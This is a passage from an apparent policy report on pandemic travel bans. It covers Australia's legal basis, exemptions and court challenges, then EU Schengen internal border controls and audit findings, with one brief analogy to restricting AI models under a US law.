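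In Pearls and Irritations' *Why Australia was not better prepared for the Covid pandemic*, Abul Rizvi, a former deputy secretary of the immigration department, objected that the audit never adequately explained why officials had turned against border closures. He doubted that they had weighed the economic cost against the deaths and hospital admissions that a highly virulent disease would cause. The record partly supports him. The stress test report compared costs and benefits, but for influenza and in general terms. The planners had also assumed that a virus would spread regardless, and a delay of a few weeks is worth much less to a government that expects this than to one that hopes to keep the virus out until there is a vaccine.

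Ministers made decisions quickly despite having no plan, but the lack of one made those decisions harder to carry out. They usually announced a restriction shortly after agreeing on it. An internal audit of the Australian Border Force, the agency that staffs the border, found that its staff often learned of changes from the news and that frontline officers could wait up to three days for revised instructions. An airline industry body said the government regularly announced a rule, sent airlines a draft with little time to respond, issued the requirements and then corrected them as problems appeared. It said other countries had consulted airlines before announcing rules publicly.

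### The exit ban and the Biosecurity Act

The legal basis of the exit ban was the Australian Government's *Biosecurity Act 2015* (2015), which sets out two steps. The first is for the Governor-General to declare a human biosecurity emergency, which can last up to three months. Section 475 allows this if the health minister is satisfied that a listed disease is harming health on a nationally significant scale, or poses a severe and immediate threat of doing so, and that the declaration is necessary to stop the disease from entering Australia or spreading there. The Governor-General made the first such declaration on 18 March 2020.

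Section 477 then allows the minister to impose any requirement that he or she is satisfied is necessary to control the disease. The minister must exercise this power personally and must first be satisfied on four points (the Act splits the third into two):

1. The requirement is likely to achieve its purpose, or at least contribute to it.
2. It is appropriate and adapted to that purpose.
3. Neither the requirement nor the way officials apply it is more restrictive or intrusive than the circumstances demand.
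4. It will last only as long as necessary.

These tests amount to a statutory form of proportionality, but the minister applies them. A court can examine whether the minister decided lawfully, but it would not normally substitute its own view of the science. Either house of parliament can normally veto, or "disallow", regulations of this kind, but the Act removes that power for emergency declarations and requirements. The requirements also override every other Australian law, and anyone who disobeys them faces up to five years in prison, a fine of $63,000 at 2020 rates, or both.

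Under the Act, the minister cannot use section 477 to impose a medical examination or treatment on an individual, and cannot direct state officials unless their government has agreed. The Act does not require consultation, but in early March the government adopted a protocol under which the minister would take expert medical advice before using the powers.

The order the Australian Government registered on 25 March is only a few pages long. It forbade people to leave and also forbade airlines and shipping companies to carry any citizen or permanent resident without an exemption, so the carriers had to check passengers. The order had no expiry date of its own and would last as long as the emergency declaration, including any extensions.

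The official justification was thin. The Australian Government's *Replacement Explanatory Statement* (2020), registered eight weeks after the ban began, repeats the statutory tests almost word for word and reports that the minister was satisfied that each was met. It says the ban covered all destinations because outbreaks were peaking in different countries at different times, so targeting particular countries would not work. But it does not explain why the existing requirement for returning travellers to isolate for 14 days was insufficient.

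The health minister, Greg Hunt, had tried to act even sooner. At 11.54 pm on 24 March, he issued an interim direction through a messaging app, and he sent a revised version at 7.53 the next morning. He signed the formal order at 11.44 am, 16 minutes before it took effect. The health department made no record of the two messages until ANAO asked for them in June 2021. It then told the auditors that the messages had never had legal effect, because nobody can enforce a section 477 requirement until it is on the public register. An officer who stopped a citizen from boarding a flight that night would apparently have had no authority to do so. As Maclean and Elphick point out, section 478 of the same Act allows the minister to give directions without publishing them, but the department did not rely on that section in its answer.

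### The entry ban and the airlines

No specific law established the entry ban, which affected far more people worldwide. Home Affairs told its ministers that the government implemented it "through policy". The Migration Act allows officials to cancel the visa of someone whose presence may endanger public health, but they must consider each person's circumstances. It gives them no power to suspend visas in bulk. A foreign student or worker with a valid visa therefore still had a legal right to enter Australia after 9 pm on 20 March.

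Home Affairs had already found that cancelling visas individually worked badly. In February, it cancelled the visas of 173 people who had arrived despite the China ban. Of these, 119 asked for a review, and the department reinstated 117 visas. It then stopped cancelling visas and tried to keep people from boarding instead.

For this it used the Advance Passenger Processing system, through which airlines had long confirmed that travellers held the right documents. The check worked as follows:

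1. The airline entered the passenger's details at check-in.
2. If the passenger's nationality or type of visa was on a list of automatic exemptions, the system cleared the passenger to board.
3. Otherwise, it told the airline to contact the Border Force's operations centre.
4. An officer there looked for an exemption and, on finding one, gave the airline a code to override the block.

Between February 2020 and June 2021, officers used this procedure to stop almost 4,000 foreign nationals from boarding. If they let someone through by mistake, Home Affairs granted that person an exemption afterwards. The ANAO tested a sample of arrivals and judged the enforcement effective at keeping out the people the government wanted to exclude.

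In a letter to the prime minister in October 2020, the home affairs minister listed four things that kept the ban going: public announcements, the shortage of flights, the possibility of visa cancellation, and the risk that airlines would have to fly rejected passengers home at their own expense. Home Affairs maintained that it did not owe rejected travellers a fair hearing, because it only advised airlines, which made the final decision. But its website instructed airline staff to "ensure that only exempt travellers board" and described the system as a way to deny boarding to everyone else. ANAO recommended that the department explain to the industry the legal basis, who made the decision, and what would happen to an airline that disregarded it.

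The arrangement was also hard to challenge. ANAO records two Federal Court cases about the exit ban and none about the entry ban. That may be partly because a traveller turned away at an overseas check-in desk had no formal government decision to contest.

### Why a firmer basis never came

Home Affairs knew its legal position was weak. It told the auditors that it had warned ministers orally from February 2020, but the earliest written evidence it could produce dated from July.

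From May 2020, officials considered replacing the policy with a section 477 requirement like the one behind the exit ban. This would have provided a firmer legal basis, but they decided against it because such a requirement has to rest on health grounds, and the government wanted to admit some groups for other reasons. For instance, it was about to restart schemes that brought in farm workers from the Pacific, who were no less likely than tourists to carry the virus. Admitting business investors was also under discussion.

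The alternative was a new law giving the home affairs minister the power to manage the entry of non-citizens during a global health emergency. Home Affairs proposed this to its minister in September 2020, the minister raised it with the prime minister in October, and the prime minister asked for a detailed proposal in November. The government considered the proposal on 24 May 2021, a year after officials had begun looking for a solution. It decided instead that the minister and the prime minister would agree on exemptions for whole groups by exchanging letters. By then the ban had operated for 14 months without serious difficulty, so nobody in government had an urgent reason to put a bill before parliament.

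### The conditions in Article 43

Under WHO's *International Health Regulations (2005)*, Australia's closures also had to meet the conditions of Article 43: scientific grounds, no reasonable alternative that restricts traffic less, notice to WHO within 48 hours and a review within three months. The full text, which Habibi, Hoffman and colleagues (2020), in *The Stellenbosch Consensus on Legal National Responses to Public Health Risks*, reproduce, adds several details:

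- The measure must comply with the country's own law and its other international obligations.
- A less restrictive alternative counts only if it would provide the "appropriate level of health protection".
- The state must take any specific advice from WHO into account. If the scientific evidence is insufficient, information from WHO and other international bodies will do.
- The duty to notify WHO applies to refusing people departure as well as entry, so it covers exit bans too.
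- Any country that the measure affects can ask for consultations.

The test of alternatives is looser than it seems, because each state largely decides what level of protection is appropriate. A government that will accept almost no infections can reject any alternative that would let in even a few.

Australia's compliance was uneven. It notified WHO of 12 travel measures, five of them late and three without a public health rationale. It gave notice of the general entry ban and the exit ban on time. But the entry ban may not have met the requirement to comply with national law, because Australia would have struggled to name the law that authorised it.

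Similar disputes had arisen earlier, during the Ebola outbreak in West Africa, when some governments told WHO that their travel restrictions were not health measures and so fell outside the Regulations. Habibi and colleagues consider this claim plainly wrong and attribute the confusion partly to WHO's inconsistent monitoring and partly to governments' unfamiliarity with the article. The main duties remain in force. *IHR Key Obligations and Rights for States Parties* (2026), a guide from the global health organisation Resolve to Save Lives, still includes the duties to use the least restrictive alternative and to give the 48-hour notice.

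### A power prepared in advance or one improvised

Improvising was no faster than using a statute in Australia. The exit ban, made under a statute, took 15 hours to get from announcement to legal force, while the general entry ban, which had no statute behind it, took about a day to take effect. The statute also made one minister answerable, let anyone read the rules, and allowed people who objected to go to court, although the government won. Airlines had a legal duty to comply with the exit ban, whereas their reason for complying with the entry ban was financial.

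The strongest case for improvisation is the China ban of 1 February. Australia had confirmed its first infection only a week earlier, and the government would have struggled to show a severe and immediate threat on a national scale. Waiting until ministers could declare an emergency would have delayed the ban. An informal measure can also be smaller and easier to adjust than an emergency order.

Emergency powers prepared in advance are also available to a government that should not use them. Maclean notes that such laws allow a government to respond to an outbreak without further scrutiny from parliament. In The Lamp's *Biosecurity Act gives health minister power “only found in a dictatorship”*, George Williams, dean of law at the University of New South Wales, called the minister's power "unfettered". That goes too far, since the four tests and the courts limit the power. But he is right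 that parliament gave up its veto in 2015, in a 700-page Act whose emergency powers attracted little notice at the time.

A legal power also needs an operational plan behind it. Australia had the Biosecurity Act for almost five years before the pandemic, but its border officers still learned of new rules from the news.

Better drafting can meet most objections to a prepared power. For example, the law could set a lower threshold for a first order that lasts only days and give parliament a veto over anything longer. An improvised power is harder to fix because the people who could formalize it properly already benefit from it. In Australia, they considered the problem for a year and settled for an exchange of letters.

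## Deciding whom a ban covers: citizens, residents and exemptions in Australia

Australia's general entry ban did not apply to citizens, but from July 2020 thousands of them could not get home because quarantine places were scarce and the federal government limited airline seats to the number of people the states would accept. The exit ban restricted citizens more directly, as did a ban on arrivals from India that lasted for 12 days in May 2021. Officials also had to decide hundreds of thousands of requests for exemption from the entry and exit bans.

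### Arrival caps and the queue to come home

On 30 June 2020, the premier of Victoria asked the prime minister to stop international flights to Melbourne while the state reorganised its quarantine hotels. Because of an outbreak in Victoria, other states were quarantining travellers from there, which used up quarantine rooms in those states. On 10 July, the prime minister and the state leaders agreed to limit arrivals at the main airports. The Australian National Audit Office found no evidence that the chief medical officer or his committee had advised on the decision.

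Officials had compared four ways of reducing arrivals and recommended the one with the least legal risk. Airlines need federal approval for their international timetables, and the infrastructure department could attach a passenger limit to that approval. The system worked as follows:

1. Each state told the prime minister's department how many arrivals it could quarantine. The federal government agreed to every change a state requested.
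2. The infrastructure department asked airlines which flights they planned to operate.
3. It divided each airport's cap among those flights, aiming for at least 25 passengers on each.
4. It made each flight's share a condition of the airline's timetable approval.

Between August 2020 and early July 2021, the caps averaged 2,785 passengers a week in Sydney, 845 in Brisbane, 761 in Perth and just under 500 each in Melbourne and Adelaide. An airline that could sell only 25 seats on a long-haul aircraft had a commercial reason to favour the highest-paying passengers.

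The government wanted citizens and permanent residents to have priority but could not reserve seats for them. According to its legal advice, the caps on arrivals were compatible with Australia's international obligations only if they closely followed quarantine capacity and did not discriminate, so the government could set places aside for a group only on health grounds. In five sample weeks between February and June 2021, returning Australians and their families took 81 to 85% of government quarantine places, and foreign nationals with exemptions took the rest. Tennis players and Pacific farm workers could arrive outside the caps if they quarantined separately, but several states put the farm workers in their ordinary quarantine hotels.

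The legal case for the caps also depended on knowing how many quarantine places existed, and federal officials did not have reliable figures. Some states stopped supplying the figures, and from January 2021 the prime minister's department stopped reporting them to state leaders. Airlines generally filled more than 80% of the seats they were allowed, but that doesn't show whether the states could have quarantined more people.

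The number of people waiting is uncertain too. In its reply to a second ANAO audit, on the return of overseas Australians, the foreign affairs department said that 26,200 people were registered as wanting to return on 18 September 2020. But the auditors found that the department did not keep reliable data on registered Australians, and they could not verify its reports on how many it had helped home. The department said that more than 24,800 had returned by Christmas, but others kept registering. Amnesty International's *StrandedAussies at risk of becoming ForgottenAussies* gave a figure of more than 34,500 in April 2021.

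### The India travel pause

On 27 April 2021, the prime minister suspended direct flights from India, including government repatriation flights, until 15 May. People could still reach Australia through a third country. To close that route, health minister Greg Hunt announced a wider ban three days later in *Travel arrangements to be strengthened for people who have been in India* (2021). It barred anyone, whatever their nationality, from entering Australia on a flight if they had been in India in the 14 days before its scheduled departure.

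The official reason was again quarantine capacity. The Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2021) described the pause as a way to let the quarantine system recover. The chief medical officer, Paul Kelly, had advised Hunt that about 1.8% of recent air arrivals were infected, up from 0.5% in February, and that more than half of the infections since mid-April came from India. The virus had also recently spread between guests in quarantine hotels in two states.

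State and federal leaders labelled India a high-risk country on 22 April, eight days before they received a method for identifying high-risk countries. The method's threshold was more than 100 infected arrivals from a country in 28 days. India had 137, and no other country had more than 29. The threshold measured the burden on quarantine but not how likely each traveller was to be infected. A country that sent many travellers could exceed it with a low infection rate, and a handful of travellers would not be enough to exceed it even if most were infected.

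The Australian Government made the order for the pause on 30 April. The order commenced on 3 May, applied to flights scheduled to leave from 12.01 am that day, and was repealed under its own terms at the start of 15 May. ANAO gives both 1 May and 3 May as the start of the pause. The earlier date probably comes from the Australian Government's online register, which lists the order as effective from its registration on 1 May.

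Anyone who broke the ban faced up to five years in prison, a fine of $66,600, or both. These were the same criminal penalties as for the exit ban, although Hunt's announcement called the fine a civil penalty.

The exemptions covered flight crew, aircraft maintenance and freight workers, diplomats, people travelling on official business and Australian medical teams. People did not qualify because they were ill or had a dying parent in Australia. Kelly had warned that the pause could leave Australians seriously ill without health care, strand them in transit or, at worst, lead to deaths. He thought a short ban with exemptions would reduce these risks, but the exemptions he recommended were mostly for people travelling for work. The order also did not apply to emergency medical evacuations or government-arranged flights, but the government-arranged flights did not resume until 14 May, the last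 day of the ban. The Market Online reported that about 9,500 Australians were in India at the time.

### Who could get an exemption

Unlike the India travel pause, the general entry ban and the exit ban automatically exempted some classes of people and let everyone else ask Home Affairs for a discretionary exemption. The table gives the main exempt classes and the decisions on discretionary requests to 30 June 2021. ANAO considers the figures for these decisions indicative because the records were incomplete.

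| | Entering Australia | Leaving Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic exemptions | Citizens, permanent residents and their immediate family; New Zealanders living in Australia; crew; diplomats; later also transit passengers, Pacific workers and business investors | Temporary visa holders; citizens and permanent residents who usually lived abroad (until August 2021); crew; freight workers; people on government business |
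| Discretionary exemptions | Critical skills; urgent medical treatment; national interest; compassionate or compelling reasons | Trips of at least three months; a close relative's illness or funeral; medical treatment; national interest; business travel (from September 2020); other compassionate or compelling reasons |
| Approved | 53,143 | 171,029 |
| Refused | 116,364 | 94,178 |
| Approval rate | 31.4% | 64.5% |

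Half of the approvals to leave were for trips of at least three months. Australia approved 90% of entry requests from foreigners with critical medical skills, but only 12% of requests from those with compassionate or compelling reasons.

Home Affairs had less than 24 hours to set up the scheme. Its staff passed requests around by email and tracked them on spreadsheets, and until July 2020 the head of the Border Force personally approved every entry exemption. Some applicants complained of waiting four weeks. An online portal opened in July, and from August the department generally decided more than 80% of entry requests within its seven-day target. But the department did not issue comprehensive guidelines for its staff until September, almost six months after the bans began.

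### Inconsistent decisions, missing reasons and weak review

The ANAO checked 71 entry requests against the department's policy and found 12 decisions that did not follow it. Nine of the 12 were refusals, out of 51 refusals in the sample. Eight of those nine applicants applied again, and seven obtained an exemption. A similar check of 71 exit requests found eight faulty decisions, seven of them refusals. The samples are too small to establish an exact error rate, but they suggest that many people with a valid case had to apply more than once.

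Similar requests could also get different answers. On one day in January 2021, an official refused to let someone go abroad to get married because weddings did not meet the criteria, although the applicant had booked flights more than three months apart. Another official approved a wedding trip the same day because the applicant said they intended to stay away that long.

An unmarried (de facto) partner of an Australian counted as immediate family and was in principle automatically exempt, but partners without certain visas first had to prove the relationship. Home Affairs took its definition of a de facto partner from migration law and told staff to apply it flexibly. In practice, approval depended heavily on evidence that the couple had lived together, preferably before the border closed. Between August 2020 and March 2021, the department approved 1,226 of the 10,379 entry requests that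 mentioned "de facto", or 11.8%. That figure includes repeat applications and presumably some weak claims, and the auditors faulted only one of the eight refusals of de facto partners in their sample. The low rate may therefore be due more to a strict standard than to staff misapplying it. The standard was hardest on couples who had not yet moved in together, because the closed border prevented them from doing so.

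Refused applicants often could not tell why. ANAO examined 51 refusals of requests to enter, and 44 gave no reason. Staff rarely asked for missing documents before refusing. Applying again was free, so people kept trying. In eight months, 5,821 people had at least five requests to enter refused, and 947 of them also received an approval. Twenty people were refused 50 times or more.

No independent body could overturn a refusal on its merits. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which handles complaints about federal agencies, could investigate the process but not change the result. For three weeks in September 2020, Home Affairs required a senior officer to review any case about to be refused a third time, then dropped the rule because so few decisions changed. When the Ombudsman suggested inviting repeat applicants to complain or ask for a better explanation, the department declined, partly because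 it feared receiving too many complaints.

Home Affairs argued that few of the more than 900,000 rapid decisions had inconsistent outcomes, but it accepted ANAO's recommendations to give specific reasons and improve its reviews.

### Economic exemptions under a health power

The exit ban relied on section 477 of the Biosecurity Act, a power limited to health grounds. In September 2020, three ministers asked the prime minister to allow business trips of any length and all trips of three months or more, and he agreed on 28 September. The Department of Home Affairs had already ruled out using section 477 for the entry ban because the power was limited to health grounds, but the Australian National Audit Office found no evidence that anyone had warned the ministers of a legal risk in allowing these trips.

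The exemption for long trips had a plausible health reason, because someone who stays abroad for three months uses a quarantine room less often than someone who makes several short trips. But the government also stopped asking for a compelling reason to travel, although its own order required one, and Home Affairs did not restore the requirement until February 2021. The department checked 1,604 people who had used this exemption and returned by mid-January, and found that 762 had been away for less than three months. That figure overstates how often travellers broke the rule, because those who followed it were more likely to still be abroad. Home Affairs nevertheless began to demand a signed declaration.

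The health argument for exempting business travel was weaker, since the virus infects business travellers as easily as tourists. The government could argue that every exemption made the ban less restrictive, as the Act requires, but it would then have had to explain why a two-week sales trip was acceptable while a two-week visit to family needed strong compassionate grounds. The difference was economic, and it would have been easier to defend under a law that allowed ministers to weigh economic costs openly. Nobody seems to have challenged this difference in court.

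### Two challenges in the Federal Court

Gary Newman, a 73-year-old citizen born in Melbourne, had been in India since March 2020. He challenged the India travel pause on 5 May 2021 and lost the first part of his case five days later. Justice Thawley's judgment in *Newman v Minister for Health and Aged Care* (2021) deals with three main arguments.

Newman argued that Hunt had not properly considered whether the ban would work or whether a milder measure would be enough. Kelly's letter did not discuss alternatives, or the risk of infection spreading in prisons if people were jailed for breaking the ban. Thawley replied that the Act did not require the minister to consider the prisons. He inferred from the papers that Hunt had read the advice and thought about how to limit the ban. He cited the exclusion of government-arranged flights as evidence, although those flights were suspended at the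 time.

Newman also claimed that the order unlawfully controlled conduct outside Australia. The judge disagreed, because a passenger committed an offence only by entering Australia, not by boarding a plane in India.

The argument with the widest consequences concerned a citizen's right to re-enter the country, which Australian common law recognises. Courts assume that parliament has not removed such a right unless it says so unmistakably. Section 477 does not mention citizens, but Thawley found parliament's intention to override the right clear, because the section lets the minister "prevent" a disease from entering, and the most obvious way to do that is to stop people from entering. A power that applied only to foreigners would be much less useful, since citizens carry the virus too.

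Newman had challenged how the minister reached his decision, so the court did not decide whether the ban was proportionate or ask whether it would have made the same decision. It also deferred the question of whether the constitution allows parliament to keep citizens out at all, which appears never to have been decided. Thawley published his reasons on 14 May, hours before the ban expired.

LibertyWorks, a libertarian group, challenged the exit ban after one of its employees applied to travel from Sydney to London. It relied on section 477(6), which prevents the minister from using a general order to impose certain measures that the Act reserves for orders against individuals. The Act lets officials stop a particular person from leaving the country for up to 28 days, and LibertyWorks argued that the exit ban did the same to everyone without the protections of an individual order.

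According to the Australian Government Solicitor's *Decisions at a glance*, three judges rejected this reading because they thought it would frustrate parliament's intention to give the minister broad powers. They accepted that the ban was harsh but held that the Act authorised it. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Federal Court of Australia upholds international travel ban during COVID-19 pandemic* described the case as one of a series of failed challenges to pandemic restrictions.

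### Complaints to the UN Human Rights Committee

Citizens stranded by the arrival caps had few grounds for a challenge in Australian courts, because Australia has no constitutional bill of rights and the caps did not formally deny anyone entry. Several turned to the UN Human Rights Committee, a body of 18 independent experts that hears complaints under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Covenant lets a state restrict departures when necessary to protect public health, but its rule on returning is stricter. Under Article 12(4), no one may be "arbitrarily deprived of the right to enter his own country".

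In 1999, the committee wrote that few, if any, circumstances could make it reasonable to deprive someone of this right. Jefferies, McAdam and Pillai (2021), in *Can we still call Australia home?*, note that the Covenant's drafters found it "inconceivable" that a government would keep its citizens out for public health reasons. The Australian government could have answered that it was only delaying people until it had room to quarantine them. But *Why the latest travel caps look like an arbitrary restriction*, in The Conversation, explained that the government would have to show that no less restrictive measure was adequate. Its poor figures on quarantine capacity would have made that difficult.

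In April 2021, the UN Human Rights Committee asked Australia to ensure the complainants' prompt return while it considered their case. This was an interim request to prevent irreparable harm, and it did not find that Australia had broken the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, although The Canberra Times called it a verdict. The government refused the request. It is unclear whether the committee later issued final views, which it could not have enforced.

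An article on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog (2021) argued that Australia relied too much on politics to keep the arrival caps proportionate, because the politicians who set them had their own goals. A state premier who accepted too many arrivals risked an outbreak in their state, while most of the people stranded by a low cap were out of public view.

### Broad bans with exemptions or narrow bans defined by risk

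In November 2021, the government used section 477 to stop arrivals from nine African countries because of the Omicron variant. It applied the same 14-day rule as for India and again cited the need to protect quarantine, but this time it exempted citizens, permanent residents and their immediate family, as the Australian Government's *Explanatory Statement* (2021) on the Omicron order sets out. The exemption means that the government had chosen to bar citizens coming from India in May, and that section 477 did not require it to. It doesn't prove that admitting them then would have been safe, because many more Australians were vaccinated by November.

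A broad ban is hard to evade and suits the first days of an emergency, when officials don't yet know where the danger lies. But officials must then decide the exceptions, and Home Affairs ruled on about 435,000 discretionary requests in 15 months. Individual decisions make sense for a dying relative or an unusual medical condition, but work poorly for people in identical positions. In 2020, Home Affairs received requests from 53 workers on the same project, with nearly the same evidence. It refused the first three but later approved all 53, when one exemption for the whole project would have been enough.

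The India travel pause needed no exemption office. Travellers could tell from their own movements whether it applied to them, and a judge could examine it within a week. It covered fewer countries than the general ban, but it was harsher for people in India because they could not apply for a compassionate exemption.

Narrow bans also depend on good information about the risk. In its official explanation for the Omicron ban, the government reported that the variant had become dominant in South Africa but gave no separate evidence about the other eight countries. It acknowledged that Omicron had already spread beyond Africa. A ban like this can penalise one group of travellers while other travellers bring in the variant.

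Under the FRONTIER Act, US officials would face a similar choice over AI, since an order could stop a model entirely or only for certain users and purposes. Australia's experience suggests that a ban should start broad if necessary, but that written categories based on the risk each group or use presents should replace it within days. An office should decide the few remaining individual cases and give reasons, and someone outside it should be able to reverse a refusal.

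## Coordinating between jurisdictions: internal border controls in the Schengen Area

Australia has no land borders, so its government could restrict travel without a neighbour's help. But Germany borders nine countries, all in the Schengen Area, and a traveller refused at one border might get in across another. Under EU law, governments had to tell one another and the European Commission whenever they restored internal border controls. EU countries sent 150 such notices between March 2020 and June 2021, and the Commission queried none of them.

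### The procedure in 2020

In 2020, the Schengen Borders Code let a country restore internal border controls only as a last resort against a serious threat to public policy or internal security. The government first had to assess whether controls would adequately remedy the threat and whether they were proportionate to it, considering their effect on free movement.

Normally a country had to give four weeks' notice and consult the others at least ten days before it started. For threats that required immediate action, Article 28 provided a faster route:

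1. The country could restore controls at once for up to ten days, but had to notify the Commission and the other member states at the same time.
2. The notice had to give the reasons, with all relevant data, as well as the dates, the borders concerned and the authorised crossing points. Where appropriate, it also had to list measures for other countries to take.
3. The country could extend the controls by up to 20 days at a time, to a total of two months, if it reassessed their necessity and proportionality.
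4. The Commission could ask for more information. Any member state could issue an opinion, and the Commission had to issue one if it doubted that the controls were necessary or proportionate.
5. Within four weeks of lifting the controls, the country had to report on how they had worked, including whether they had been effective and proportionate.

Germany's notices in the spring of 2020 followed these limits almost to the day. They covered periods of 10, 20, 20 and 10 days, which used up the two months. They then covered a further 30 days from 16 May, presumably under the ordinary procedure, which allowed renewable periods of up to 30 days and normally a total of up to six months.

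The Code gave the Commission no veto. A government that disregarded its opinion risked, at worst, a lawsuit.

### Reading health into "public policy"

Public health was not among the grounds for internal border controls. But the European Commission's *COVID-19 Guidelines for border management measures to protect health* (2020) accepted on 16 March that, "in an extremely critical situation", a country could restore controls in response to a contagious disease. The accompanying press release, excerpted in CDE Almería's *COVID-19 Commission presents guidelines for border measures to protect health*, explained that public policy may include public health in such situations. At least seven countries had started new controls by then.

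The reading is defensible, since an epidemic that overwhelms hospitals threatens public order in the ordinary sense of the words. But it also meant the Commission was approving what governments had already done. Once the grounds were stretched to include disease, the only real limits left were the tests of last resort, proportionality and duration.

The guidelines also pointed out that a country could carry out health checks on everyone who entered without formally restoring border controls. According to the press release, the difference was that officers could refuse entry under border controls. The European Court of Auditors thought this distinction was not clear enough in practice. A government could describe what were effectively border controls as health checks and not notify anyone.

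### The rush of March 2020

On 24 February, the EU's crisis management commissioner, Janez Lenarčič, said that any measures at internal borders should be based on scientific evidence and coordinated with other countries. Austria and Slovenia began controls at their borders with Italy on 11 March, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Freedom, security and justice*. Italy then had more than half of Europe's recorded cases. By 13 March, the Commission had received formal notice of controls from only Austria, Hungary and the Czech Republic, as Agence Europe's *Member States requested to consult each other before re-establishing controls* reported, and the home affairs commissioner was urging governments to coordinate with their neighbours.

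Schengen countries mostly acted before coordinating. The European Commission's list, *Member States’ notifications of the temporary reintroduction of border control* (2026), shows that 15 countries had controls against COVID-19 by 20 March 2020, nine days after Austria began. Thirteen were EU members, and Slovakia became the fourteenth EU member in April, when the number peaked. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Number of Schengen countries with controls at internal borders* (2020), which also counts countries outside the EU, put the total at 18 by the end of April.

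Neighbours had little time to react. On 18 March, the German Federal Ministry of the Interior (2020) told the Commission, the European Parliament, the Council of the European Union and the other home affairs ministers that Germany was extending its controls to air travel, and the extension began the next day. France enforced its COVID-19 entry rules through checks it already had in place, mainly because of terrorism, according to a Council document.

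Entry rules also differed. According to a table of national measures published by the International Transport Forum, Austria admitted people from Italy, Switzerland and Liechtenstein only if they had a health certificate no more than four days old or agreed to two weeks of home quarantine. Austria exempted cross-border workers and people driving through without stopping. Germany turned back people whose travel was not essential.

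### What the auditors found in the notices

The European Court of Auditors reviewed all 150 notices that EU countries sent between March 2020 and June 2021. Of these, 141 concerned COVID-19 at least in part. It also read the follow-up reports, the Commission's internal files and a sample of ten notices from 2015 to 2019. The audit did not cover the four Schengen countries outside the EU.

| What the Code required | What the auditors found |
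|---|---|
| A notice whenever a country restored controls | None from Slovenia in 2020 or 2021, and none from Slovakia in 2021 |
| Dates, duration and scope | Present in all 150 notices |
| Names of the authorised crossing points | Often missing |
| Evidence of last resort and proportionality | Insufficient in all 150 |
| A Commission opinion in case of doubt | None during the pandemic |
| A report within four weeks of lifting | 12 received; nine countries had failed to submit some or all of theirs |
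| A yearly Commission report on the Schengen Area | None since 2015 |

The auditors set a high standard for showing that border controls were a last resort. They looked for comprehensive statistics and a comparison with alternatives, such as police checks away from the border or temperature screening by health officials. Few governments could have produced this evidence immediately in March 2020, but its absence is harder to excuse when they renewed the controls. Finland renewed its controls without a break until July 2021, although the borders they covered changed, so it had more than a year to compare alternatives.

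The follow-up reports were no more convincing. Ten of the 12 dealt with proportionality only briefly and in general terms, and just three mentioned alternatives. Hungary argued that its controls had been proportionate because it had few cases, but that argument would justify any measure in force at the time. Spain argued that its controls could be considered proportionate given what other countries had done. By that reasoning, each country that restores controls makes it easier for the next to justify doing the same.

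The auditors examined what governments had written down, so their findings do not prove that the controls were disproportionate. A government may have had good reasons that it never put in a notice. But the Code placed the burden of proof on the government, and the Commission could not assess reasons that the government had not given it.

The Commission could have asked for the missing information. In the auditors' older sample, the four notices sent since November 2017 were also inadequate, and the Commission had requested more information each time, though the answers were still insufficient. Before the pandemic, EU countries had never sent more than 18 notices in a year, but in 2020 they sent 99. The auditors found that the Commission had stopped asking because of this increase. It had therefore given up its main check when governments were reintroducing border controls most often.

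Slovenia and Slovakia carried out border checks without giving notice of them. In summer 2020 and spring 2021, Slovenian police checked travellers at all the country's borders for a negative test or registration for quarantine. Slovakia ran similar checks in spring and summer 2021. The Commission told the auditors that it knew of no unreported controls, but it had no reliable system for finding any.

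The Commission knew even less about the travel bans that border officers were enforcing, because EU free movement law did not require countries to report them. It pieced the rules together from government websites, the media, complaints and direct contact with governments. Taking a country to court was hardly practical, because a case can take years and becomes inadmissible once the breach has ended, and most COVID-19 restrictions would have ended by then.

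### Two detours around German controls

On 16 March 2020, Germany began checking travellers at its borders with Austria, Denmark, France, Luxembourg and Switzerland to enforce a ban on non-essential travel. It left its border with Belgium open, so a traveller refused entry at the Luxembourg border could still enter Germany through Belgium.

The auditors wrote that this route stayed open for the first three weeks. It may have become harder to use sooner, because the Commission's list shows that Belgium notified controls at all its internal borders from 20 March. But Germany's notices that spring never included the Belgian border, so a driver who got into Belgium would have met no notified German check when crossing into Germany.

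The same thing happened the following year under stricter rules. On 14 February 2021, Germany restored controls on its borders with the Czech Republic and the Austrian region of Tyrol to keep out new variants of the virus. This time it generally refused entry even to people who were only passing through on their way home. However, Germany's border with Poland remained open, and there were no controls between Poland and the Czech Republic, so a Czech traveller could go around through Poland.

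A detour does not make a control useless. It takes time, and many people will cancel a trip rather than drive through a third country. The people most likely to make the effort are those with a strong reason to travel, who are not necessarily those least likely to be infected. (How far border controls slowed the virus at all is a separate question.)

Germany could have closed the gap by checking everyone who arrived from Poland, but this would have greatly burdened people who had nothing to do with the Czech outbreak. Or it could have asked Poland to check arrivals from the Czech Republic. The Code provided for such cooperation. A notice could list measures for other countries to take, and several countries could send a joint notice. But every COVID-19 entry in the Commission's list comes from a single country.

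In early 2021, Spain and Portugal gave separate notices of controls at their shared border, starting on 31 January. They renewed the controls at similar intervals until the end of April and ended them no more than a day apart. Coordinating the dates was easier for them than for Germany, since Portugal has no other land neighbour.

### Hungary's rules by nationality

From 1 September 2020, Hungary refused entry to foreigners, including citizens of other EU countries. The auditors describe only one exemption, for Czech, Polish and Slovak citizens with a negative test. These three countries and Hungary form the Visegrad Group, a political alliance.

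The exemption depended on a traveller's passport, not on infection rates across the EU. As the auditors describe the rule, a Czech living in Prague could enter with a negative test, while an Austrian neighbour with the same result could not. In October, Hungary introduced compulsory quarantine but exempted Czech, Polish and Slovak citizens who had booked accommodation for that month, as well as Hungarians and their families returning from those three countries if they tested negative.

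Australia had also treated travellers differently by nationality, but only to separate its own citizens, residents and some close relatives from everyone else. Hungary was ranking foreign EU citizens by country of origin, and EU law prohibits discrimination between EU citizens on grounds of nationality. The Commission's March guidelines also allowed a country to require people to isolate on arrival only if it required the same of its own nationals.

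Hungary did notify its September controls. The entry in the Commission's list gives public health protection as the reason and all internal borders as the scope, but does not mention nationality. The Code did not explicitly require governments to explain how they would treat citizens of different EU countries equally, and none of the 12 follow-up reports included such an explanation.

### Green Lanes and the transport contacts

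Coordination worked much better for freight. On 19 March 2020, lorry queues were 20 to 50 km long at crossings between Germany and Poland and more than 20 km long between Germany and France. At some borders, drivers waited over 24 hours, even when they were carrying medical supplies.

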